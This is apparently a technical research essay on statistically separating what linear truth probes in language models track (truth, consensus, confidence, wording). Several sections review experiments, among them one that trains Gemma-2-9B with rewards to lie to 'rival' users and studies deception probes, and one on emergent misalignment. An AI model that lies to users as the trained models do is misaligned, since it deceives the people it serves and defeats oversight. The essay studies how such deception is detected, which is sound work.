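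Correcting for measurement error makes estimates less precise. In Nab and Groenwold's data on pregnant women, regression calibration raised the estimated effect of blood pressure on a marker of kidney function from 1.18 to 2.04, but widened the interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the sample sizes needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.2 when the confound is strong. The required sample is 200 observations if the confound is measured perfectly, 400 if it is measured with a reliability of 0.8, and about 2,300 at a reliability of 0.4.

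### Suppression and negative shares

A common share can be negative, which seems impossible for a share of variance. Let a probe's score correlate at 0.5 with truth and at 0 with consensus, while truth and consensus correlate at 0.5. Then R²(T) = 0.25, R²(H) = 0 and R²(TH) = 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.333, which gives

unique to truth = 0.333 − 0 = 0.333

unique to consensus = 0.333 − 0.25 = 0.083

common = 0.25 + 0 − 0.333 = −0.083

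The two predictors explain more together than the sum of what each explains alone, which statisticians call suppression. Their unique shares therefore add up to 0.417, more than the total of 0.333. The common share of −0.083 is the difference between the total and that sum, and doesn't mean that any variance is negative.

The regression weights are 0.667 for truth and −0.333 for consensus, so the probe scores true statements higher and popular ones lower. With both properties coded +1 or −1, the average score is 0.33 for popular truths, 1 for unpopular truths, −1 for popular falsehoods and −0.33 for unpopular falsehoods. Most popular statements are true, which raises their average score enough to offset the penalty for popularity, so popular and unpopular statements both average zero. A researcher who checked only the correlation with consensus would conclude that consensus has no effect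 on the probe's score. Training data with unusually many popular myths might give a probe such a negative weight.

*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of suppression from ordinary redundancy, in which both predictors lose some weight when they enter a regression together. The table applies the paper's correlations to a truth probe and adds a row for a score–consensus correlation of 0.22. In every row, truth correlates at 0.44 with the score and at 0.60 with consensus.

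| Score–consensus correlation | Pattern | Weight of truth | Weight of consensus | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | Redundancy | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.102 |
| 0.22 | Negative suppression | 0.48 | −0.07 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | Negative suppression | 0.59 | −0.26 | −0.032 |
| 0 | Classical suppression | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.109 |
| −0.20 | Reciprocal suppression | 0.88 | −0.73 | −0.296 |

In the extra row, consensus has a negative regression weight, but the common share is still positive. A positive common share therefore doesn't rule out suppression, so researchers should report the regression weights alongside the shares. With three predictors, redundancy and suppression can also partly cancel within a single share.

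Suppression occurs in real data too. Battcock and Schutz (2021), in *Emotion and expertise*, asked 30 trained musicians how positive or negative 48 excerpts from Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* sounded, and partitioned the average ratings among the rate of notes, the pitch height and whether the piece was in a major or minor key. Faster and higher-pitched excerpts sounded more positive, but faster excerpts tended to be slightly lower in pitch, so rate and pitch partly concealed each other's effects, and their common share was −0.018. The published table gives the share common to all three properties as +0.0247, but the shares add up to the total only if it is −0.0247, and the percentage beside it is also negative.

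### When truth reaches the score through confidence

Even with perfect measurement, controlling for a rival can be the wrong thing to do. Like Grömping's pair described earlier, these two causal diagrams lead to the same regression:

Diagram A: truth → confidence → score

Diagram B: truth ← wording → confidence → score

In diagram A, facts influence the text a model learns from, the model becomes more confident in true statements, and the probe reads that confidence. In diagram B, the researcher copies true statements from an encyclopedia and makes false ones by swapping a word. The familiar wording of the true statements, not their truth, raises the model's confidence, which the probe again reads.

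If truth and confidence correlate at 0.5 and confidence and score at 0.8, truth and score correlate at 0.4 in both diagrams. The partition is identical:

| Share | Diagram A | Diagram B |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to truth | 0 | 0 |
| Unique to confidence | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Common | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In diagram A, confidence is a mediator, meaning that truth affects confidence, which then affects the score. In diagram B, the association between truth and score is spurious, and controlling for confidence rightly removes it. Mediation and confounding are "identical statistically", according to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), and researchers can distinguish them only on conceptual grounds. To tell the diagrams apart, a researcher would have to change the truth of statements while keeping their wording equally familiar.

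*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses the term "overcontrol bias" for the bias that comes from controlling for a mediator when estimating a total effect. In diagram A, the total effect of truth on the score is 0.4, and controlling for confidence reduces the estimate to zero. Controlling for confidence is appropriate when testing whether truth affects the score by any route that bypasses confidence. A researcher who wants to know whether a probe adds anything to the model's token probabilities should control for confidence. If the researcher only wants the score to respond to truth, a unique share of zero is not necessarily a failure.

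Controlling for consensus can cause a milder form of the same bias. If a model estimates what other people believe partly from its own confidence, its consensus estimate is an effect of the mediator. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for such a variable amounts to partially controlling for the mediator. Measurement error adds another problem. In both diagrams, measuring confidence with a reliability of 0.7 would give truth a unique share of 0.017, which could be mistaken for a direct route from truth to the score.

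A mediator can also share a hidden cause with the outcome. Cinelli and colleagues show that controlling for the mediator then creates a spurious association between the predictor and the outcome. For example, a probe's score might track only a statement's fluency, with a correlation of 0.8. Fluency is unrelated to truth, but both raise the model's confidence, which correlates at 0.5 with truth and at 0.6 with fluency. The score has zero correlation with truth overall. But among statements with equal confidence, the false ones tend to be more fluent, because something other than truth must have raised the model's confidence in them. Adding confidence to the regression therefore gives truth a weight of −0.32 and a unique share of 0.077, larger than in the main example. A researcher who reported only shares would miss the negative weight, which is the warning sign.

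### Near-collinearity

When truth and consensus almost always agree, the regression has few statements from which to separate them. The usual measure of this is the variance inflation factor (VIF), which for truth is

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²_T(HC))

In the main example, consensus and confidence explain 39 percent of the variance in truth, so the VIF is only 1.6. If half the statements are true, half are popular, and popular opinion is right about 95 percent of them, truth and consensus correlate at 0.9. The VIF with consensus alone is then 5.3, so 1,000 statements give about as precise an estimate of the weight of truth as 190 would if truth and consensus were unrelated.

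Many researchers drop or merge predictors when the variance inflation factor (VIF) exceeds 4 or 10. Van der Lubbe, Valderas and Kontopantelis (2026), in *The effect of collinearity and sample size on linear regression results*, argue against fixed limits. They simulated regressions with 100 to 100,000 observations and VIFs of up to 50. As long as the regression included every relevant predictor, the 95 percent intervals contained the true coefficient about 95 percent of the time, even at a VIF of 50. Collinearity did make the estimates less precise. At a VIF of 50, the average error in a coefficient whose true value was 2 was 0.99 with 100 observations and 0.03 with 100,000. Leaving out a relevant predictor caused bias, which collinearity greatly amplified. Dropping consensus because it overlaps with truth is therefore the worst response, since the regression would then attribute to truth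 whatever consensus explains.

Collinearity also magnifies the effects of noise. If truth and consensus correlated at 0.9 instead of 0.6 in the first example of this section, the false unique share for truth would rise from 0.028 to 0.108. At the same 0.9 correlation, a pure truth probe that correlates at 0.8 with truth would have a unique share of only 0.122, even if consensus were measured perfectly. When truth and consensus agree on every statement (the aliasing described earlier), the VIF is infinite.

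### Intervals for the shares

Researchers usually bootstrap to get intervals for the shares. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, refit all seven regressions, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the values for each share form its interval.

The bootstrap should resample whole groups of related statements, such as paraphrases, negations or sentences built on one template, just as folds should keep these groups together. For example, a dataset might contain 2,000 statements made up of 200 facts in ten wordings each, with half of the unexplained variation in the scores common to all wordings of a fact. The standard formula for grouped data gives 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, so these statements provide about as much information as 2,000 / 5.5 ≈ 364 independent ones. Resampling single statements would make the intervals less than half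 as wide as they should be.

Battcock and Schutz resampled their listeners' responses but kept the same pieces of music. Their interval of 0.048 to 0.158 for the unique share of note rate therefore describes how much the result might change with other listeners, not with other music. Similarly, repeatedly sampling a model's answers about a fixed list of statements doesn't show how much the result might change with other statements.

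An interval for a unique share also can't test whether the share is zero. Even a useless predictor raises R-squared slightly, so its interval will usually lie just above zero. The shuffling tests described earlier are better for this, provided they also keep related statements together.

A correct interval does not remove bias either. In the consensus probe example, with its spurious truth share of 2.8 percent, allowing for groups of ten wordings would reduce the t-statistic from about 10 to 4.4, which is still highly significant. The researcher also has to correct for measurement error, and should re-estimate the reliability in every bootstrap round so that the interval includes the uncertainty of the correction.

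## Building data in which the concepts disagree

If truth and consensus agree on every statement, no correction for noise can separate them. The researcher needs data in which some true statements are unpopular and some false ones are popular.

### An experiment with a secret bit

Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how badly aliasing can mislead, using a game simple enough that every label is known. The prompt gives a language model the value of an access flag, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the game reassigns the letters to the values on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the next letter.

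Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, to play this game. After training, the model lied to rivals on every trial and told allies the truth at least 99.8 percent of the time. Jayabahu then trained two linear probes to predict the flag's true value from the activations just before the answer, one using only ally trials and the other using both ally and rival trials. On about 150 held-out rival trials, the probe trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer across three training runs, while the probe trained on both scored 1.000 in all three.

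The mixed-fitted probe recovered the true value perfectly from the same activations, so the 0.006 is not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. The labels explain the result, because on ally trials the true value is always the same as the answer the game prescribes. A truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe fitted on those trials use the same activations and the same labels, so they are the same probe.

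On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Swapping the labels turns every correctly ranked pair into an incorrectly ranked one, so

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A truth probe that scores 0.006 is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.994. Jayabahu checked this identity in 751 combinations of model configuration and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error, as the algebra requires. The identity holds for any scores, so it can't be used to predict which label a probe will follow. Aliased data can produce either kind of probe. Two other models gave rivals the same value regardless of the flag, and their probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

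The 0.994 is also ambiguous, because Gemma gave rivals the prescribed answer every time. The probe may have tracked the answer the game prescribed or the answer Gemma was about to give.

Some of the mixed-fitted probe's improvement over the ally-fitted one could come from extra data. It was trained on about 700 trials and the ally-fitted probe on about 350, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Mixed fitting also needs labelled examples of deception, which someone monitoring a model for undiscovered deception may not have.

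A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit. The mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 by layer 4 of 42, so it may be detecting a copy of the bit from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out. In a harder version, the prompt gives the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, and the model has to infer the bit. There the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which is evidence against simple copying. But the model in this version had been instructed to deceive, and it lied to rivals only about half the time. Three attempts to train a model to deceive reliably on the harder version failed.

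### Refitting a probe for each condition

Researchers often compare prompts or models by fitting a new probe for each one. With aliased data, the fitting itself can create differences between them. Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals using 15 different wordings, fitted a probe on ally trials for one wording, and tested it unchanged on the other 14. Its AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000, while those of probes refitted for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

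For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both were 100 percent accurate on held-out ally trials. Ally trials can't show which is the better truth probe, so small changes in the activations can presumably affect which solution the fitting finds. Someone who saw only the refitted scores might conclude that the wording had reversed how the model represents truth.

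Keeping a probe unchanged is not always better, though. When Jayabahu applied a mixed-fitted probe from the original game to the game with the inferred bit, the probe scored as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Reporting both results shows how much of a difference depends on refitting.

### Measuring how often two labels agree

Aliasing is often partial, and its extent can be calculated before anyone trains a probe. Some deception probes learn from pairs of instructions, one honest and one deceptive, with a label recording which instruction the model received. That label matches "the model lied" only when the model obeys. If both instructions are equally common, and the deceptive one always asks for a lie, Jayabahu shows that

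agreement = ½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8 percent of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the deceptive one, so the instruction label and the lie label agreed on 78.5 percent of trials. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its two labels always agreed. A model that follows instructions more consistently therefore provides less evidence about whether the probe learned to detect the lie or the instruction.

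If two labels agree on a share p of cases, collecting about n disagreements takes n / (1 − p) cases. For 25 disagreements, that is 116 cases at 78.5 percent agreement, 500 at 95 percent and 2,500 at 99 percent, while at 100 percent no number is enough. Twenty-five is Jayabahu's minimum for attempting a test, and a precise estimate requires many more.

### Why opposed labels are aliased too

One response to aliasing is to build a test set in which truth and its rival disagree, which can expose a probe that tracks the rival. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, for example, builds sets in which truth conflicts with likelihood, a persona's belief or compliance with instructions. But if truth and its rival disagree in every example, the set is aliased too, because each still predicts the other.

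The same problem arises in industrial experiments. *Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) gives an example with four runs of a chemical process, two at 250 degrees with 1.0 percent catalyst and two at 200 degrees with 1.5 percent. If the yield differs between the two pairs, either the temperature or the catalyst could be responsible, because one always goes up when the other goes down.

Let T be truth and R the rival, each coded +1 or −1, and suppose a probe's score is aT + bR plus noise. When the labels always agree, the score is (a + b)T plus noise, so the data reveal only the sum of the weights, as the first section showed. When the labels always disagree, the score is (a − b)T plus noise, which reveals only the difference. If a − b = 0, the score could depend on neither property or on both equally. Pooling the two sets makes it possible to find both weights. NIST's *Improving fractional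 factorial design resolution* describes the same remedy in engineering, where adding runs to a completed experiment to break up a specific pattern of aliasing is called a partial foldover.

### From two AUROCs to two shares

Published studies may report separate AUROCs for data in which truth and a rival agree (the aligned set) and data in which they disagree (the opposed set). Under certain assumptions, these two numbers are enough to calculate the shares. Suppose a probe has an AUROC for truth of 0.95 on the aligned set and 0.30 on the opposed set. Suppose also that the sets are the same size, that half the statements in each are true, and that the noise in both is normal with a standard deviation of 1.

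As shown earlier, AUROC = Φ(d / √2), where d is the distance between the average scores of true and false statements. That distance is 2(a + b) in the aligned set and 2(a − b) in the opposed set. Reversing the formula gives

2(a + b) = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.414 × 1.645 = 2.326

2(a − b) = √2 × Φ⁻¹(0.30) = 1.414 × (−0.524) = −0.742

The solution is a = 0.396 and b = 0.767. Truth and the rival are uncorrelated in the pooled data, so they share no explained variance, and the variance of the scores is a² + b² + 1 = 0.157 + 0.588 + 1 = 1.745. Truth explains 0.157 / 1.745, or 9 percent of this, and the rival explains 0.588 / 1.745, or 34 percent.

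The same probe would look very different on an ordinary set in which the rival agrees with truth on 95 percent of statements:

| | Pooled aligned and opposed sets | Ordinary set |
|---|---|---|
| Unique to truth | 0.090 | 0.013 |
| Unique to the rival | 0.337 | 0.049 |
| Common | 0 | 0.502 |
| AUROC for truth | 0.67 | 0.93 |

The probe's weights are the same in both columns. On the ordinary set, half of the variance can't be assigned to either property, and the AUROC of 0.93 doesn't show that the probe depends more on the rival property than on truth. The pooled set does show this, but its variance shares don't describe how the probe would perform on ordinary statements.

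The conversion fails when either AUROC is 0 or 1, because Φ⁻¹ is then infinite. If the opposed AUROC stays at 0.30 while the aligned one approaches 1, both shares approach 50 percent regardless of the probe's real weights. Jayabahu's refitted Llama probe has perfect accuracy on ally trials and 0.080 on rival trials, so its results can't be converted.

Unequal noise also distorts the result. If the noise in the opposed set had a standard deviation of 2, the same two AUROCs would imply shares of 1.3 percent for truth and 26 percent for the rival. The conversion also requires roughly normal scores and one probe with the same weights in both sets. A researcher who has the individual scores should pool them and run the regression directly.

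### When a probe follows agreement

The interaction term described earlier, here T × R, is +1 when truth and its rival agree and −1 when they disagree, so it also captures a score that depends on agreement. This matters for one of the oldest rival concepts in this debate, "true and commonly believed". A probe for that concept would give a high score only to popular truths:

| Statement | Truth (T) | Consensus (H) | Agreement (T × H) | Average score |
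|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular truth | +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| Surprising fact | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Popular myth | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Obvious falsehood | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

These averages equal T + H + T × H. If the four kinds of statement are equally common, a regression on truth and consensus alone would assign them equal shares of the variation and leave the rest unexplained. Adding the product to the regression shows that all three terms explain the same amount. The product's contribution distinguishes this probe from one that only adds truth and consensus.

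The two AUROCs can't measure the effect of the product, because the product is constant within the aligned set and within the opposed set and so can't change the ranking in either. The product is also identical to the label that records which set a statement came from. If the aligned statements came from honest prompts and the opposed ones from deceptive prompts, an effect of the prompt would look the same as an effect of agreement. The two sets should therefore use the same prompts, topics and style wherever possible.

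### A balanced set for truth and consensus

A balanced set contains equal numbers of popular truths, surprising facts, popular myths and obvious falsehoods. Truth and consensus are then uncorrelated, and the variance inflation factor is 1 instead of the 5.3 calculated earlier.

Surprising facts and popular myths are hard to find. Surveys like the one about the brain and learning are a good source of candidates, but the researcher should choose among them using the model's estimate of consensus rather than the survey figure.

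Selecting statements by a noisy estimate leads to regression to the mean. Suppose the model's estimates of how many people in 100 would accept a statement average 20 for false statements, and the researcher selects myths with estimates of 80. If the estimates have a reliability of 0.7 among false statements, fresh estimates for these myths will average only 20 + 0.7 × 60 = 62. Fresh estimates for surprising facts will rise toward the average for true statements. Some of the correlation between truth and consensus therefore returns, even though the original estimates looked balanced. Averaging several estimates before selection reduces this shift, and fresh estimates afterwards show how much remains.

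The model's confidence has to vary within each of the four groups. A model is likely to be sure about popular truths and obvious falsehoods, and less sure about myths and surprising facts. Confidence would then be high where truth and consensus agree and lower where they disagree, so it would be confounded with the product T × H. To prevent this, each group needs some statements the model is sure about and some it is unsure about, making eight groups in all.

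Signed confidence is harder to balance because each group needs some statements that the model accepts and some that it rejects. A strong model may reject very few popular truths. An imperfect balance is acceptable in that case, because the regression can estimate the weights without a correlation of exactly zero, as long as there are enough exceptions.

We found no published dataset that crosses truth, perceived consensus and confidence in this way. The closest design is in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026), which crosses an answer's correctness with the model's own judgement of it. Lu had four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answer each mathematics and film question several times. Lu then kept one correct and one incorrect answer per question, asked the model whether each was correct, and discarded questions on which either judgement was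 uncertain.

Lu then fitted a direction by subtracting the average activations of incorrect answers from those of correct ones, without using the self-judgements. When tested on the other subject, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. Correctness and self-judgement always disagree in this comparison, so the result shows only which of them influenced the ranking more.

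In a further analysis, Lu used all four combinations, included the interaction, and tested two directions, one built to isolate self-judgement and the other to isolate correctness. In every transfer between subjects, the scores from both directions depended more on self-judgement than on correctness. The results cover only questions on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, so they don't show how common such conflicts are in ordinary use.

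### Surface cues in truthfulness benchmarks

TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, could supply myths, but wording partly distinguishes its true answers from its false ones. Its current version pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier could separate the true answers from the false ones with 68.9 percent accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715 without seeing the questions. The classifier used six surface features: two measures of negation, hedging words, word count, average word length and word repetition.

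Negation was the strongest cue. The word "no" appeared in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. The correct response to a misconception is often to deny it, so a probe trained on these answers could learn to detect denial.

Some benchmarks have more leakage. On HaluEval QA, a set of accurate and hallucinated answers, the same six features had an AUROC of 0.973, largely because the hallucinated answers averaged 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Others, such as the physical-reasoning benchmark PIQA (AUROC 0.509), had almost none. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that ordinary text also confounds truth with style, topic and frequency, so collecting natural statements would not avoid the problem.

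Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pairs that most reinforced the cues. On the remaining 476 pairs, the six features had an AUROC of 0.528. These pairs may still contain cues that the six features miss. The cleaning also removed most of the pairs in categories that a balanced set needs, leaving only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 6 of 21 on myths and fairytales.

Writing each claim in both an affirmative and a negated form avoids that loss:

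| Claim | As stated | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fact | True and popular | False and unpopular |
| Obvious falsehood | False and unpopular | True and popular |
| Popular myth | False and popular | True and unpopular |
| Surprising fact | True and unpopular | False and popular |

With equal numbers of each type of claim, negation is unrelated to truth, to consensus and to whether the two agree. If the data contained only myths and their negations, every negated statement would be true. The researcher still has to measure consensus separately for a claim and its negation, because people may not reject the negation exactly as often as they accept the claim.

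### Changing the training set or the test set

Testing an existing probe on a balanced set shows which concept it tracks. Retraining on balanced data produces a different probe, so its success can't show that the original probe tracked truth.

Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on fixed representations from nine language models, using either the full TruthfulQA, random subsets of 476 pairs, or the cleaned set of 476 pairs. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. These pairs reversed the surface cues, so the false answers contained the negation, hedging and extra length typical of true ones.

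| Source of the representations | Full training set | Random 476 pairs | Cleaned 476 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 24.2% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| ModernBERT-base | 61.8% | 45.6% | 73.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

The reversed test set showed that the Llama classifier relied on something that conflicted with truth. Cleaning the training set reduced that reliance, and the random subsets show that having fewer pairs was not the cause. Cleaning significantly improved five of the nine classifiers. It made no significant difference to any of them on another 131 pairs with natural wording, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

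A more varied training set can also show that a better probe is possible. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, such as empirical facts and facts within fiction. These probes scored only about 0.55 on lies told to please a user and on data in which the user expects falsehoods. A probe trained on all these kinds of data together performed well on each of them, so the activations contained a direction that the narrower probes had missed. But the researchers tested this joint probe only on kinds of data it had been trained on, so its success doesn't show that it would work on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

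## Do truth probes follow what people believe?

A probe could follow the opinion of people in general, of the user, or of a character the model is playing, and evidence that it follows one does not show that it follows the others. Most experiments vary the user's or a character's opinion, which takes only a sentence in the prompt. General opinion is harder to vary, and researchers have tested it least.

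### TruthfulQA and the truthful-persona hypothesis

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, in 2021. According to *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023), larger models were at first generally less truthful on it, but later work found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size.

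Internet text contains both facts and misconceptions, with no labels, so it is unclear how a model could learn to tell them apart. Joshi and colleagues propose that models do it by learning about sources. Some sources are accurate on many topics and share other features, such as a formal style. By grouping these sources, a model can represent a "truthful persona", roughly the kind of writer who gets things right. A probe that followed this persona would reject the learning-styles myth, because careful sources reject it, but would fail where those sources are wrong.

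Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A linear probe using only the question predicted whether the model's answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of about 65 percent. Fine-tuning on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions raised truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39 to 74 percent, and fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered it to 10 percent. They also trained small models on arithmetic from invented agents, some of which usually misread the operators. Probes for truthfulness worked better on unfamiliar operators when the same agents were reliable across operators.

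The evidence fits the persona hypothesis, but it does little to show whether probes track how widely a claim is believed. A probe given only the question cannot be scoring a claim, and Joshi and colleagues suggest it detects style or a false presupposition. They conclude that truthful personas exist in the model but leave open whether the features behind them are spurious.

TruthfulQA alone can't separate truth from popularity, because the truth and popularity labels are opposites wherever its false answers are popular. Joshi and colleagues did not add ordinary facts and falsehoods or measure perceived consensus, so their results can't show how much truth and consensus each contribute independently of the other.

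A probe's accuracy on TruthfulQA can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) trained probes on the benchmark without labels, using Chinchilla-70B. Accuracy was poor with a plain true-or-false prompt but improved when the prompt told the model to answer "without falling prey to any common myths". The differences were less systematic in other models.

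Some of a probe's score may reflect neither truth nor opinion. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". People have no opinions about these things, yet ordinary two-way probes confidently classified many of the statements as true or false.

### Characters who disagree with the truth

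Inventing a character with known errors separates truth from belief more cleanly. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 data sets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In the addition data set, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

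The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's output matches the correct answer, and tested them on Bob's. In the main comparison, they counted only questions where Alice and Bob disagree. An AUROC of 1 then means the probe's scores always follow the truth, and 0 means they always follow Bob's answers.

To summarise the results, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between two reference probes a probe recovers:

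share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89 percent of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe's AUROC was 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor of 0.53 to the ceiling of 0.87.

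These results come from middle layers. Probes trained on the same data at later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead of the truth. Probes trained on Bob's answers also worked on Alice's prompts, which suggests that the models represent both answers whichever one they give.

Mallen and colleagues broke the correlation between truth and one character's answers, but not the correlation between truth and general opinion. Nearly everyone agrees with Alice about addition, so a probe that resembled the human simulator would also pass this test. A probe that tracked how confident the model was in the correct answer before fine-tuning would pass too. The data set closest to a real misconception concerns regional capitals, where Bob picks the most populous city and would name New York City as the capital of New York State. The models had trouble learning Bob's errors there, and the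 floor and ceiling, 0.89 and 0.93, were too close together for the recovered share to mean much.

The published averages can't be used to separate the two labels' contributions, because the labels are exact opposites on the questions where Alice and Bob disagree. But Mallen and colleagues released their models and data, so a researcher could also score the questions where Alice and Bob agree, and run the regression on both sets of questions.

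Shares can be calculated almost directly from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. They gave film reviews to the language model Chinchilla, adding either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. Probes trained without labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was actually positive. Because her opinions were random, they were uncorrelated with the correct answers. If both the labels and the probe's verdicts are evenly balanced, a probe that agrees with a label in a fraction a of cases has a correlation of 2a − 1 with it. Agreement of 95 percent with Alice would therefore give her opinion a share of 0.90², or 81 percent, while agreement of 50 percent with the correct answers would give truth a share of zero.

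This is the clearest case of a supposed truth probe following an opinion, but it has two important limits. Logistic regression with truth labels worked well in the same experiments, so the failure came from training without labels. The prompt also described Alice as an expert with whom everyone agrees, which makes her opinion identical to the stated consensus. Farquhar and colleagues also give a simpler explanation, that the probes may have detected only whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

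In another version, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion about the case in question. In the examples, she answered correctly except about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained by contrast-consistent search predicted her wrong answers about companies. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

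### Beliefs from past eras

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses beliefs that real people once held. In the study, Llama 3.3 70B played 15 historical personas, including Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. The study compared two kinds of false statement for each persona, with 120 of each. "Era-believed" statements, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light, were widely accepted at the time. "Era-false" statements cover similar topics but would have seemed false even then. Since both kinds are false, truth can't explain a difference in their scores.

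The researchers trained the truth probe on ordinary statements from Marks and Tegmark's data. They then induced each persona in several ways and measured how much the probe's scores changed. The table shows the average changes at layer 30 and the gap between the two kinds of statement at layers 30 and 56.

| Method | Era-believed | Era-false | Gap, layer 30 | Gap, layer 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
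| 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt | −0.50 | −1.38 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| System prompt describing the persona | −0.91 | −1.88 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers | −0.07 | −1.67 | 1.60 | 0.93 |

Scores fell for both kinds of statement, but less for falsehoods the persona would have believed. Open Character Training, a more thorough method that trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook, produced a gap of 0.56 at layer 56.

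These gaps are in raw score units. Sturgeon and colleagues also used a calibrated scale on which ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. On that scale, fine-tuning on in-character answers raised the average score of era-believed statements by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were true and accepted at the time scored 0.86. Open Character Training had a larger reported lift of 0.124. Which training method had the larger effect therefore depends on the scale, and the raw gaps don't mean that the probe came to classify the persona's beliefs as true.

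If fine-tuning raised the statements' scores by 0.05 to 0.43, they started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. Their former popularity doesn't seem to be the reason, because era-believed and era-false statements scored nearly the same before the model adopted a persona. Both kinds may sound more plausible than the falsehoods in the probe's training data. The similarity is only weak evidence against the idea that the probe gives higher scores to popular beliefs, because the model presumably represents the era-believed claims as ones that most people no longer accept.

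The experiment also included true statements. If the probe followed the persona's belief, adopting the persona should have raised the probe's scores for truths the persona accepted relative to truths it would have rejected. At layer 30, that difference was +0.24 without a persona and −0.21 with the system prompt, neither significantly different from zero. The difference also fell under the other lighter methods. Open Character Training did lower the scores of rejected truths on Llama, but only when the probe was retrained on the new model.

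Part of the gap also appeared without the right persona. For the biographical method, the gap of 0.88 at layer 30 fell only to 0.67 when the facts came from other personas, and neutral encyclopedia facts still produced a gap of 0.33 to 0.36. On the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only the matching facts produced a positive gap.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and this could explain much of the result. After a prompt about Darwin, a sentence about the aether is more likely than a falsehood no Victorian would have written, so a probe that followed likelihood would also show a gap. The researchers did not measure how likely each statement was in context. Unique shares also can't be computed from average scores alone, because they depend on how much scores vary within each group. But the statements and code are public, so a researcher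 could compute a share for persona belief and include likelihood as a rival explanation.

The paper also studies emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. This training raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28 on the calibrated scale. General opinion is a poor explanation for that shift because few people hold such views.

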